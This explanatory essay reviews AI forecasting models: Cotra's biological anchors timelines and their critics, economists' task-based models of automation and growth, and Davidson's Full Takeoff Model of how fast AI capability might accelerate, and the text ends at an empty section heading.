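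Cotra doubts that anyone could design a model that compact soon. She finds the genome more useful as a hint about how much of an ordinary model's training has to involve long horizons. She also points out that mice have about as much DNA as people. If the genome's size determined the cost of training, somebody could have trained the video-game learner for under $3 million, but several attempts at similar learning had failed. The genome also resembles the design of a learning algorithm more than a trained model, because an adult's brain contains everything the person has learned since birth.

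For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She then raises this a thousandfold because AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, and artificial products tend to cost thousands of times more to make than their natural counterparts. This gives a median of 10^27 FLOP, which a later adjustment raises to 10^28.

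The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra puts that period at 10^16 seconds and assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, with the average one computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP per second. The product is 10^41 FLOP, 18 orders of magnitude more than DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. She thinks human engineers can probably do better than natural selection, because animal populations were as large as their habitats allowed, which is wasteful for a search, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence.

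### The weights

Before combining the anchors, Cotra adjusted each distribution to reflect that no one had yet built transformative AI. If AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $1 million, had been enough, some company would probably have built it. She therefore set the probability below 10^23 to zero and reduced it by a shrinking amount up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. She made no matching cut at the top, although the rapid progress of deep learning by 2020 would also be surprising if the field still had fifteen orders of magnitude to go.

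| Anchor | Median training requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She treats the long-horizon neural network as a cautious default and gives an 80% chance that it, or something needing less compute, would have worked. She could see someone choosing one in three instead, but not much less. She assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total computation would fall short, and in that case she assumes that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. She thought a reasonable person might put this possibility at 25%, but she knew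 of no good argument for 50%. AlphaStar's training took less computation than one second of evolution, so by the logic of the evolution anchor it should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

Some later accounts give different numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), for instance, lists five anchors and puts the evolution figure at 10^45.

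### What a developer can afford

Affordable compute depends on how much someone will spend and how much computation a dollar buys. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the richest country, based on projects such as the Manhattan Project. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every two and a half years, levelling off after about six orders of magnitude of growth.

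Bio Anchors assumes that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years. It caps the total reduction at between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure progress on a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Algorithmic progress has since been much faster than she assumed.

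A simplified version of the calculation, with medium horizons, assumes that American GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, and that the compute requirement halves every three years.

| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Required compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^32 |
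| 2045 | $440 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^31 | 9 × 10^31 |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 |

The lines cross in 2046. The same arithmetic gives 2027 for the lifetime anchor, 2035 for short horizons, 2042 for the genome anchor and the early 2060s for long horizons. The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP becomes affordable only late in the century, when the price of computing is close to the lowest that Cotra thinks possible. Her own curves flatten gradually instead of running straight into a limit, so her dates are somewhat later.

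### The forecast and the 2022 revision

With the full distributions, the model gives an 8% chance that someone can afford the training run by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. It does not reach 90% this century, partly because of the 10% that Cotra set aside.

To build transformative AI, developers who can afford the compute also need data, suitable training environments and people who can make the system reliable, and regulation could slow them down. But they might also find a cheaper method than training one enormous model. Cotra thought these considerations roughly cancelled out at the median, which she rounded to 2050. She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, which left little time to clear unforeseen obstacles, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would have had decades to find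 other methods. She regarded any median between 2040 and 2080 as defensible.

When Cotra posted the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux". Within two years she had moved to the early end of that range. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 50% by about 2040. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough to set off the larger transformation, which is a lower bar than automating science in general. She also doubted that meta-learning was necessary, which made short horizons more plausible. But according to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she became slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which pointed towards a later date.

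The 2040 date is Cotra's personal judgement, not an output of the original model. The difference between her forecast and the model's is modest by 2050. Epoch AI's later comparison lists the probability of transformative AI by that year as 47% for the report and 60% for Cotra herself.

### Is the brain a useful guide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach, in a dispute that Scott Alexander reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky argued that technologies rarely match the efficiency of the natural systems they replace. Planes don't flap their wings, and a telescope forms images much as an eye does but differs from it by orders of magnitude in every important respect. He concluded that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, puts no useful limit on what an AI will need.

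He also objected to treating algorithms and compute as interchangeable. Suppose someone had to build a professional-level Go program using only the methods of 2006, but with 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Researchers were then just beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, and the extra compute would not have made up for the ideas they lacked. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from a similar change of method, which a steady halving time cannot represent. He thought this made early dates more likely, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find better ones.

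Part of this criticism affects the forecast less than it might seem. The three neural network anchors use the brain only to set the model's size, and everything else in them is based on the behaviour of real neural networks. A tenfold error in the brain estimate changes the training requirement by a factor of about sixty, which moves the crossing date in the simplified calculation by five to eight years. Astral Codex Ten observed in 2026 that even dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result.

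But if Yudkowsky is right, the error could be far larger than tenfold, and Cotra had only weak evidence against that. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which she found consistent with what the models could do. Karnofsky cites a comparison by an Open Philanthropy intern, who concluded that AI could probably match the most impressive things honeybees do. However, comparing a bee's abilities with those of a program that plays StarCraft is largely subjective, and even if the framework holds for brains the size of an insect's, it may not hold for brains the size of a human's.

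Other critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that no amount of trial-and-error training will produce human reasoning without fundamentally new ideas. Karnofsky thought they might be right but wouldn't bet on it, since they had never been able to predict which tasks would be hard for AI. He added that the forecast would be too early only if a growing, well-funded field couldn't discover the missing ideas in several decades.

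### Hardware prices and fixed inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report, for all its elaborate detail, rests on one assumption, that computing will keep getting cheaper as it has under Moore's law, the trend of chips doubling in density every couple of years. If that continues for long enough, somebody can eventually afford almost any amount of computing the report says is required, however strange the reasoning behind the estimate. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it turns the assumption about cheaper computing into a date.

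The reply understates the objection, since a stall in chip progress is far more likely than a meteor strike. In the simplified calculation, freezing the price of computing at its 2025 level moves the medium-horizon crossing from 2046 to the late 2060s, even if algorithms keep improving at the same pace. Nostalgebraist also made a brief point that turned out to be more important, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress had very little basis.

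Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model as overconfident. It represents required compute as a distribution covering about twenty orders of magnitude, but affordable compute as a single line, because Cotra gave one value each to the rate at which prices fall, the growth of spending and the pace of algorithmic progress. These rates compound over decades, so a small error in one becomes a large error in the date. For example, if algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two years instead of every three, the requirement falls by a factor of about 33,000 over thirty years instead of about 1,000. Using a range for each rate would have given more probability to very early and very late dates. When Hobbhahn reran the model in 2022 with his preferred inputs, the median was 2036.

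In the discussion of her draft, Cotra had agreed that a proper version would include uncertainty about algorithmic progress and that the range would be wide.

### An upper bound or a date

Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report valuable. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that the report estimates when a crude and extremely expensive way to build transformative AI will become affordable, not the year transformative AI will arrive. On this reading, the new methods Yudkowsky raised don't undermine the conclusion that transformative AI is likely this century, because they could only bring the date forward.

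This bound is a good answer to people who think the whole idea is far-fetched. It is much less helpful to someone choosing between 2030 and 2050, the kind of choice Open Philanthropy wanted the model to inform. It also holds only if the crude method would work, compute is the main obstacle and computing keeps getting cheaper.

The evolution anchor matters more to this argument than its 10% weight suggests, because it is the closest thing in the report to an upper bound on the compute needed. Karnofsky considers it very conservative, since machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a developer repeating evolution would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their brains. Cotra thought the brains would probably take most of the compute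 but admitted that this was less clear. If she was wrong, 10^41 FLOP is too low to be an upper bound. She deliberately left out some obvious savings, such as smaller populations, to offset any compute she might have missed, but nobody knows whether the two are of similar size.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that Yudkowsky's point still stands, because the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs and the biological comparisons got that seriously wrong. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised the model, replaced the anchors with his own estimates of the compute required. Like Davidson, he kept the comparison between required and affordable compute.

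## Economists' models of automation and growth

Bio Anchors forecasts the year when somebody can afford to train a transformative model. It doesn't describe the economy before then, when AI can do some work but not all of it, or how fast output would grow afterwards. Economists have models that cover both periods. Most of these models treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began with the spinning jenny, so economists can check them against two centuries of economic history.

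### Output as a collection of tasks

The economist Joseph Zeira published the basic model in 1998. Production requires many tasks. People do each task until somebody automates it, and from then on machines can do it instead. Zeira combined the tasks in a Cobb-Douglas function, which simplifies to

Y = A · K^f · L^(1−f)

where f is the share of tasks that machines do. In the long run, output per person grows at g/(1−f), where g is the growth rate of technology, because a richer economy builds more machines and the machines make it richer still. If technology improves by 1% a year, raising f from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5% to 2%.

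The trouble is that automation advanced throughout the twentieth century while American growth, and the share of income going to the owners of capital, stayed roughly constant. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one explanation, that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter, offered another. They combined the tasks in a CES function with a negative ρ, so that the tasks left to people limit the whole:

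Y = A · [f · (K/f)^ρ + (1−f) · (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K/f is the amount of capital available for each automated task, and L/(1−f) is the amount of labour available for each human task. When f rises, the same capital is spread over more tasks and the same labour over fewer. Output rises as long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. Automation in this model therefore has the same effect as making workers more productive.

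It also produces Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in an industry such as farming, its products get cheaper and it shrinks as a share of the economy, while spending shifts towards whatever is still hard to produce. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. They end up doing almost everything, yet the economy grows steadily and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. That result assumes automation is the only kind of technical progress, which the three economists consider too extreme. If the machines themselves also improve, growth usually speeds up or the division of income changes.

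Computers are the best real example of the Baumol effect. They have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not visibly accelerated. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

### How much the remaining tasks limit output

The limit is tightest when no task can substitute for any other. Take an economy with 100 workers and 100 equally necessary tasks, one worker to each. AI learns to do 50 of the tasks in unlimited quantities. The 50 displaced workers join the other 50, so every remaining task has two people on it, and output doubles. If AI does 90 of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten people and output rises tenfold. In general, automating a share f of the tasks raises output by at most

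1/(1−f)

and even infinitely fast AI can't raise it further without taking on more tasks.

Easier substitution loosens this limit. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for the general case with a negative ρ, in which the gain is 1/(1−f) raised to the power (ρ−1)/ρ:

| Share of tasks automated | No substitution | ρ = −2.3 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
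| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 1,000 |

At ρ = −0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies output by eight. This is twice the ceiling in the earlier CES example because displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and double the human input there, which the earlier example held fixed.

The predicted rise in GDP depends heavily on whether workers can move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti keep workers in their current tasks. If AI does cognitive work worth a third of GDP in unlimited quantities, and ρ is −2.3, they find that GDP rises by less than 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which lets workers move, gives nearly 80% with the same numbers. The lower figure is more realistic for the first few years, since a displaced programmer can't quickly become an electrician, but over decades people do change occupations.

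The two pairs of economists also disagree about ρ. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of −1.2 to −0.14 from research on how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy. They think only a value below −2 would prevent a huge rise in output, and that such values are probably implausible. Jones and Tonetti use −2.3. They argue that estimates of how easily capital replaces labour overstate how easily one task can replace another, because firms respond to rising wages partly by automating more tasks. This is a good argument for the lower value, although all the evidence comes from machines that could do only a narrow set of things.

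Even at −2.3, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 27. But this is a one-time gain, and its effect on annual growth depends on how long the automation takes. A hundredfold increase in output means growth of 30% a year if it takes about 18 years, and about 6% a year if it takes 80. The gains are also larger in the later stages of automation. With no substitution, automating the first tenth of tasks adds 11% to output, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. The table also assumes unlimited AI labour. If chips could supply only ten times as much work on each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with every task automated.

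### Automating production and automating research

AI can automate the production of goods and services, the invention of better technology, or both. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed models of both kinds of automation and rewrote them in a common notation.

For production, the simplest case is a machine that can do everything a worker can:

Y = A · K + B · L

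Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is what one worker produces. Machines can now build more machines without more people, so output grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve. If A also rises, so does the growth rate. Labour's share of income, B·L divided by total output, falls towards zero because the number of machines grows while the number of workers does not.

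Natural resources slow this down but don't prevent it. They account for less than 5% of income today, so if all work were automated, capital's share would rise from about 33% to 95%. Long-run growth in this version is g/(1−f), as in Zeira's model, where g is the growth rate of technology and f is capital's share. Growth would therefore rise from 1.5 times the growth rate of technology to 20 times. A harder resource limit could eventually stop growth, but Trammell and Korinek don't expect the economy to reach one soon.

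The effect on wages is much less certain, because workers would receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total. If machines are very good but imperfect substitutes for people, adding more machines makes human work more valuable and wages rise quickly. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate, or fall towards zero if natural resources are also scarce, since ever more machines use the same land. Wages can also fall if owners move capital from the equipment human workers use into robots.

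Automating research alone may do surprisingly little for long-run growth. In the research law, technology grows at R^λ/S^β. When people do the research, R grows at the rate of population growth, n, and technology settles at a growth rate of n·λ/β. If machines do the research but production still needs people, R grows with output, which means with technology and population together. Steady growth then requires λ·(g + n) = β·g, which gives

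g = n · λ/(β − λ)

If λ/β is about one-third, the usual estimate, automation raises the rate of technological growth from n/3 to n/2, where n is the population growth rate. With population growth of 1% a year, technological growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

There could still be a large surge on the way. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. Such a surge might not last if only research were automated, but it could produce the machines that automate production too.

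If λ is larger than β, research alone can make growth explode. There is some evidence that this condition holds for chips and AI software, the subject of later models of AI research automating itself. But growth may still not explode if experiments have to be run in sequence, however many researchers are available, or if progress depends on lessons from using technology in the real economy. In some theories, faster research also discourages investment and so slows innovation, because each invention earns money only until the next one replaces it. Aghion and colleagues add that better researchers do not change how many discoveries are left to make.

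| What machines take over | Growth | Labour's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, imperfect but easy substitution | growth rate keeps rising | falls to zero | rise quickly |
| Production, perfect substitution | growth rate keeps rising | falls to zero | stagnate |
| Production, perfect substitution, scarce resources | higher but steady | falls to zero | fall towards zero |
| Research only | from little change to explosive | probably stays above zero | depend mainly on production |
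| Production and research | explosive in most cases | as for production | as for production |

Automating both has such a large effect because each offsets the other's diminishing returns. Output explodes if capital's exponent in production, α, is above 1 − λ/β, which is 0.68 if λ/β is 0.32. Capital's share today is far below that, but full automation would raise it to 0.95 or higher. Output would then follow the kind of curve that Roodman fitted to economic history.

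### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu himself expects very little from AI in the near future. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a task model too, but reduces it to one multiplication by means of a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving

If AI cut costs by 13% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, for example, productivity would rise by 0.65%. The working-paper version of Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* uses existing studies to estimate the cost savings and the tasks' share of GDP, and puts the productivity gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports his forecast that AI would raise American GDP by less than 2% over a decade, or under 0.2 percentage points a year.

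Acemoglu's result is sensitive to its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with his figure of less than 0.1. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses his framework. It classes about 42% of current jobs as potentially exposed to AI, meaning that AI could automate at least half of their activities.

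*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out its effect on research. That omission matters less over ten years than over fifty. A bigger limitation is that his inputs reflect what AI could do when researchers measured it. His estimate is a reasonable way to value a tool that makes some tasks cheaper, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that learns to do most of the others.

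### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can replace people in most or all tasks. Their strongest argument for explosive growth covers both production and research. If AI automates all work, an economy can reinvest its output in every important input, as in Roodman's model.

Their second argument requires no technological progress, only cheap AI workers. Using Cotra's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, they calculate that the hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, the economy could grow by more than 30% a year if it invested a fifth of its output, as rich countries normally do. But if the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second, the hardware would cost $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely until hardware gets cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. Their third argument rests on the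 one-time gain from automating most tasks within a few years.

They then work through nine objections. One is that regulation could keep AI out of courts and hospitals or restrict training. They doubt such rules would hold everywhere for decades, given the money and military power at stake. They note that Britain's bans on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers failed to contain the industrial revolution. Another objection is that land and energy will eventually run short, but they calculate that the world could build on about a hundred times as much land as it does now and use a thousand times as much energy. A hundredfold expansion at 30% a year would take less than 18 years, so these limits leave room for a short period of explosive growth.

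The objection about unreliable AI is harder to dismiss, because if AI systems do not dependably do what people want, someone has to supervise them, and supervision becomes the bottleneck. If people have to keep a quarter of all tasks and ρ is −2, then under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output could grow at most eightfold. If that took more than eight years, growth would average less than 30% a year.

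They judge each of these objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but warn that several depend on the same uncertain ρ, so their chances of being wrong are not independent. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also caution that the argument applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

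### Where the gap comes from

Most of the gap between less than 2% in a decade and 30% a year comes from the share of tasks that AI takes over. If AI did 5% of tasks in unlimited quantities, with ρ at −1, even Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give a gain of only 11%, or about 1% a year for a decade. Acemoglu also assumes much smaller cost savings, and leaves out faster research and a growing population of AI workers. The two forecasts cover different technologies over different periods, so both could be right. The important question is how soon AI will move from a small share of tasks to nearly all of them.

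Jones and Tonetti use the historical record to model how automation affects growth. In their model, automation leads to more research, which leads to more automation. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their usual pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower scenario, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever, so economists can't tell from recent growth figures whether a permanent bottleneck lies ahead.

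The calibration is shaky because nobody keeps statistics on which tasks machines have taken over. The two economists instead asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. The fast scenario also assumes that AI will spread no faster than computers did. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation to happen much earlier.

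### No compute and no date

These models don't represent AI training runs, and most of them take the pace of automation as given. Aghion and colleagues set it themselves and admit that economists don't know enough to model it properly. Trammell and Korinek attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Erdil and Besiroglu use compute to estimate what an AI worker would cost, but their equations don't determine when anyone could train one. Jones and Tonetti's model produces dates, but they depend on how fast machines in general improve, and none is a date for AGI.

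The economists' models can therefore turn a forecast of automation into a forecast of growth, but they need the automation forecast as an input. The Full Takeoff Model supplies one by making the share of tasks that AI can do depend on effective compute.

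## The Full Takeoff Model (takeoffspeeds.com)

Bio Anchors projects chip prices, algorithms and training budgets along fixed trends, no matter how much work AI can already do. The Full Takeoff Model, from Davidson's 2023 report, lets partly capable AI speed up those trends. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced the model's website, where visitors can change the inputs and see how the forecast changes. Epoch AI also wrote the code and ran the simulations.

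The basic calculation is a division:

takeoff time = distance ÷ speed

The distance is the effective FLOP gap, measured here from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which is the sum of the growth rates of its three components:

years to cross the gap = gap / [g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)]

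Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example with a gap of six orders of magnitude. If software and FLOP per dollar each grow at 40% a year and spending grows at 30%, effective compute grows at 110% a year. These are continuous rates, so 230% a year equals one order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

### How wide the gap is

Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from one to eight plausible. He relied on indirect evidence because nobody had trained an AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work, let alone all of it.

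He first set an upper limit of twelve orders of magnitude on the gap, because his median compute requirement for AGI is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and the largest training run he knew of in 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24. He then lowered the limit to nine because he judged that a run 300 times larger would still not produce AI able to do 20% of tasks.

Within that limit, the most direct evidence is how much more training some tasks take than others. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of language tests, and the last test to pass 90% needed about four orders of magnitude more training compute than the first. Davidson subtracted one order of magnitude because newer training methods use compute more efficiently, then added two because paid work varies much more than language tests do, for a total of five. Game-playing systems suggest the gap could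 be wider still. DeepMind's AlphaStar had about as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-1 but took about four orders of magnitude more compute to train.

Evidence from brain size suggests a much narrower gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 such steps, or roughly 110 points, which he thinks would be enough to go from performing less than 20% of economic tasks to performing nearly all of them. A model ten times larger takes about a hundred times more compute to train, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. This argument is weakened by the differences between AI's strengths and a person's. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do.

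The gap might also be narrow because automating part of a job is awkward. Davidson imagines an economy with 100 basic tasks, in which every job requires 90 of them and nobody uses AI for a job until it can do 80 of its 90 tasks. AI has almost no effect while it learns most of the tasks, and then it takes over all the jobs at about the same time.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests (orders of magnitude) | Weight (1 to 5) |
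|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement for AGI | upper limit only | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | about 5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | narrower than otherwise | 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | about 3 | 2 |
| Longer training horizons for harder tasks | more than 5 | 2 |

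A reviewer of the draft argued that several of these figures are lower bounds and shouldn't be averaged (*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*). Comparing people of different intelligence, for example, leaves out the ways a task can be easy for people but hard for AI. The gap must be at least as large as the highest lower bound, so averaging that bound with lower ones makes the estimate too small. The objection is sound and implies a slower takeoff. The difficulty of partial automation implies a faster one, but Davidson never put a number on it.

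### How fast human effort alone would cross it

Davidson thinks governments and investors will underestimate AI until they "wake up" to its value. In the model, this happens when AI could do 6% of cognitive tasks. Investment then grows as fast as Davidson thinks practical.

| Component | Growth per year after "wake-up" |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 31% |
| FLOP per dollar | about 25% at first, rising over many years towards 88% |
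| World spending on AI compute | 22% |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest training run | 75% until it reaches a limit |

He describes these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For the growth of chip production, he looked at the revenue of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had grown at 14% to 29% a year, and at munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew at 20% to 45%. He also considered that a chip factory takes two to five years to build. He settled on 22%, or a doubling roughly every three years.

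The growth rates for software and chips come from the research law. Davidson reduces it to one main number, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles, or 1/β in the earlier notation. From 2006 to 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew at 5.4% a year, while the computation a dollar could buy on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, grew at 28%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of 5.2. From 1970 to 2008, r was about 7.

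His figure for software, 1.25, is much less certain. The compute needed for a fixed image-recognition score had fallen at a rate of 52% a year, and research effort had grown at roughly 20%, which would make r about 2.6. Like Cotra, Davidson assumed that algorithms for AGI improve more slowly than algorithms for a narrow benchmark, which halved the figure. He estimates that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

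Growth in FLOP per dollar speeds up only slowly because r applies to cumulative effort. If annual spending on chip research suddenly starts growing at 17% instead of 5%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing at even 10% a year.

Just after wake-up, the four growth rates add up to about 150% a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Davidson doubts that one training run could ever use more than about a tenth of the world's compute. Once the largest run reaches that limit, growth drops to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Growth averages about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year over the crossing, so the gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years to cross. At the growth rates in Bio Anchors, it would take 11 to 15 years.

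### One step of the simulation

The full model recalculates the growth rates at every step. It starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines which tasks AI can do. Under Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP, half at about 5 × 10^33 and all at 10^36. Automating a task also requires enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does it, but this is rarely a constraint.

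People, AI and equipment then go into three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives all three the same kinds of input: capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity. In simplified notation, each function first combines the cognitive tasks:

N = [Σ wᵢ · (Lᵢ + eᵢ·Cᵢ)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

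N is total cognitive work. For each task i, wᵢ is its weight, Lᵢ is the number of people doing it, and Cᵢ is the compute used to run AI on it. eᵢ is the amount of human work that one unit of compute can replace, which is zero until AI can do the task. People and AI are perfect substitutes within a task, but Davidson sets ρ to −0.5 across tasks, so the tasks still left to people limit the total.

Another CES function combines this cognitive work with capital, K:

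Y = A · [a·K^θ + (1−a)·N^θ]^(1/θ)

A is total factor productivity, a is the weight on capital, and θ sets how easily thinking can replace equipment. Some tasks always require machines and buildings, so even unlimited AI can't raise output forever. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. For software research, the model uses compute for experiments in place of capital.

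The output of the research functions is research effort, R. It adds to the cumulative total, Q, which in turn determines software efficiency, S:

Q̇ = R^λ and S = Q^r

FLOP per dollar follows the same rule with its own r, which falls as chips approach physical limits.

Suppose that software researchers have accumulated four units of effort and add one unit a year. Cumulative effort is growing at 25% a year, so software efficiency grows at 1.25 × 25%, or 31%. If AI then takes over half of the research tasks and annual effort rises to four units, cumulative effort grows at 100% and software efficiency at 125%. Efficiency then doubles in under seven months instead of more than two years. This example leaves out λ, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel. The boost would also fade as the cumulative total grew, unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

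The production function for goods and services matters because its output funds everything else. If automation raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. The next step then begins with better software, cheaper computing and a bigger budget, and AI can do a few more tasks.

### From eight years to three

In the full model, crossing the four orders of magnitude without any help from AI takes about 12 years, rather than the eight from the simple division, because the model adds bottlenecks such as the delay between designing a better chip and producing it. Automation makes the crossing about two and a half times faster, so takeoff lasts about five years with best-guess inputs.

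The Monte Carlo simulation gives a median takeoff of about three years. If AGI needs little compute, the gap can't be wide, or AI would already be automating much more of the economy. Excluding combinations of low compute requirements and a wide gap lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff to about four years. Some runs also make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens takeoff by another year. In such a run, AI might already be able to do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks.

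| Estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, human effort only | 8 years |
| Full model, best-guess inputs, human effort only | 12 years |
| Full model, best-guess inputs, with automation | 5 years |
| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 3 years |

Takeoff length varies very widely around the median. In a tenth of the runs that reach full automation by 2100, takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years, and in another tenth it lasts more than 12.5 years. When Davidson counts only tasks in AI research, the median rises to 4.3 years because the 20% mark comes earlier.

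The speed of takeoff also depends on whether it is measured by its effect on the economy. In the website's *Monte Carlo analysis*, world economic growth takes a median of 2.4 years to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, and 74% of the runs meet this definition. A forecast of a slow takeoff may therefore be compatible with a forecast of a three-year takeoff.

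### Why the model has several dates

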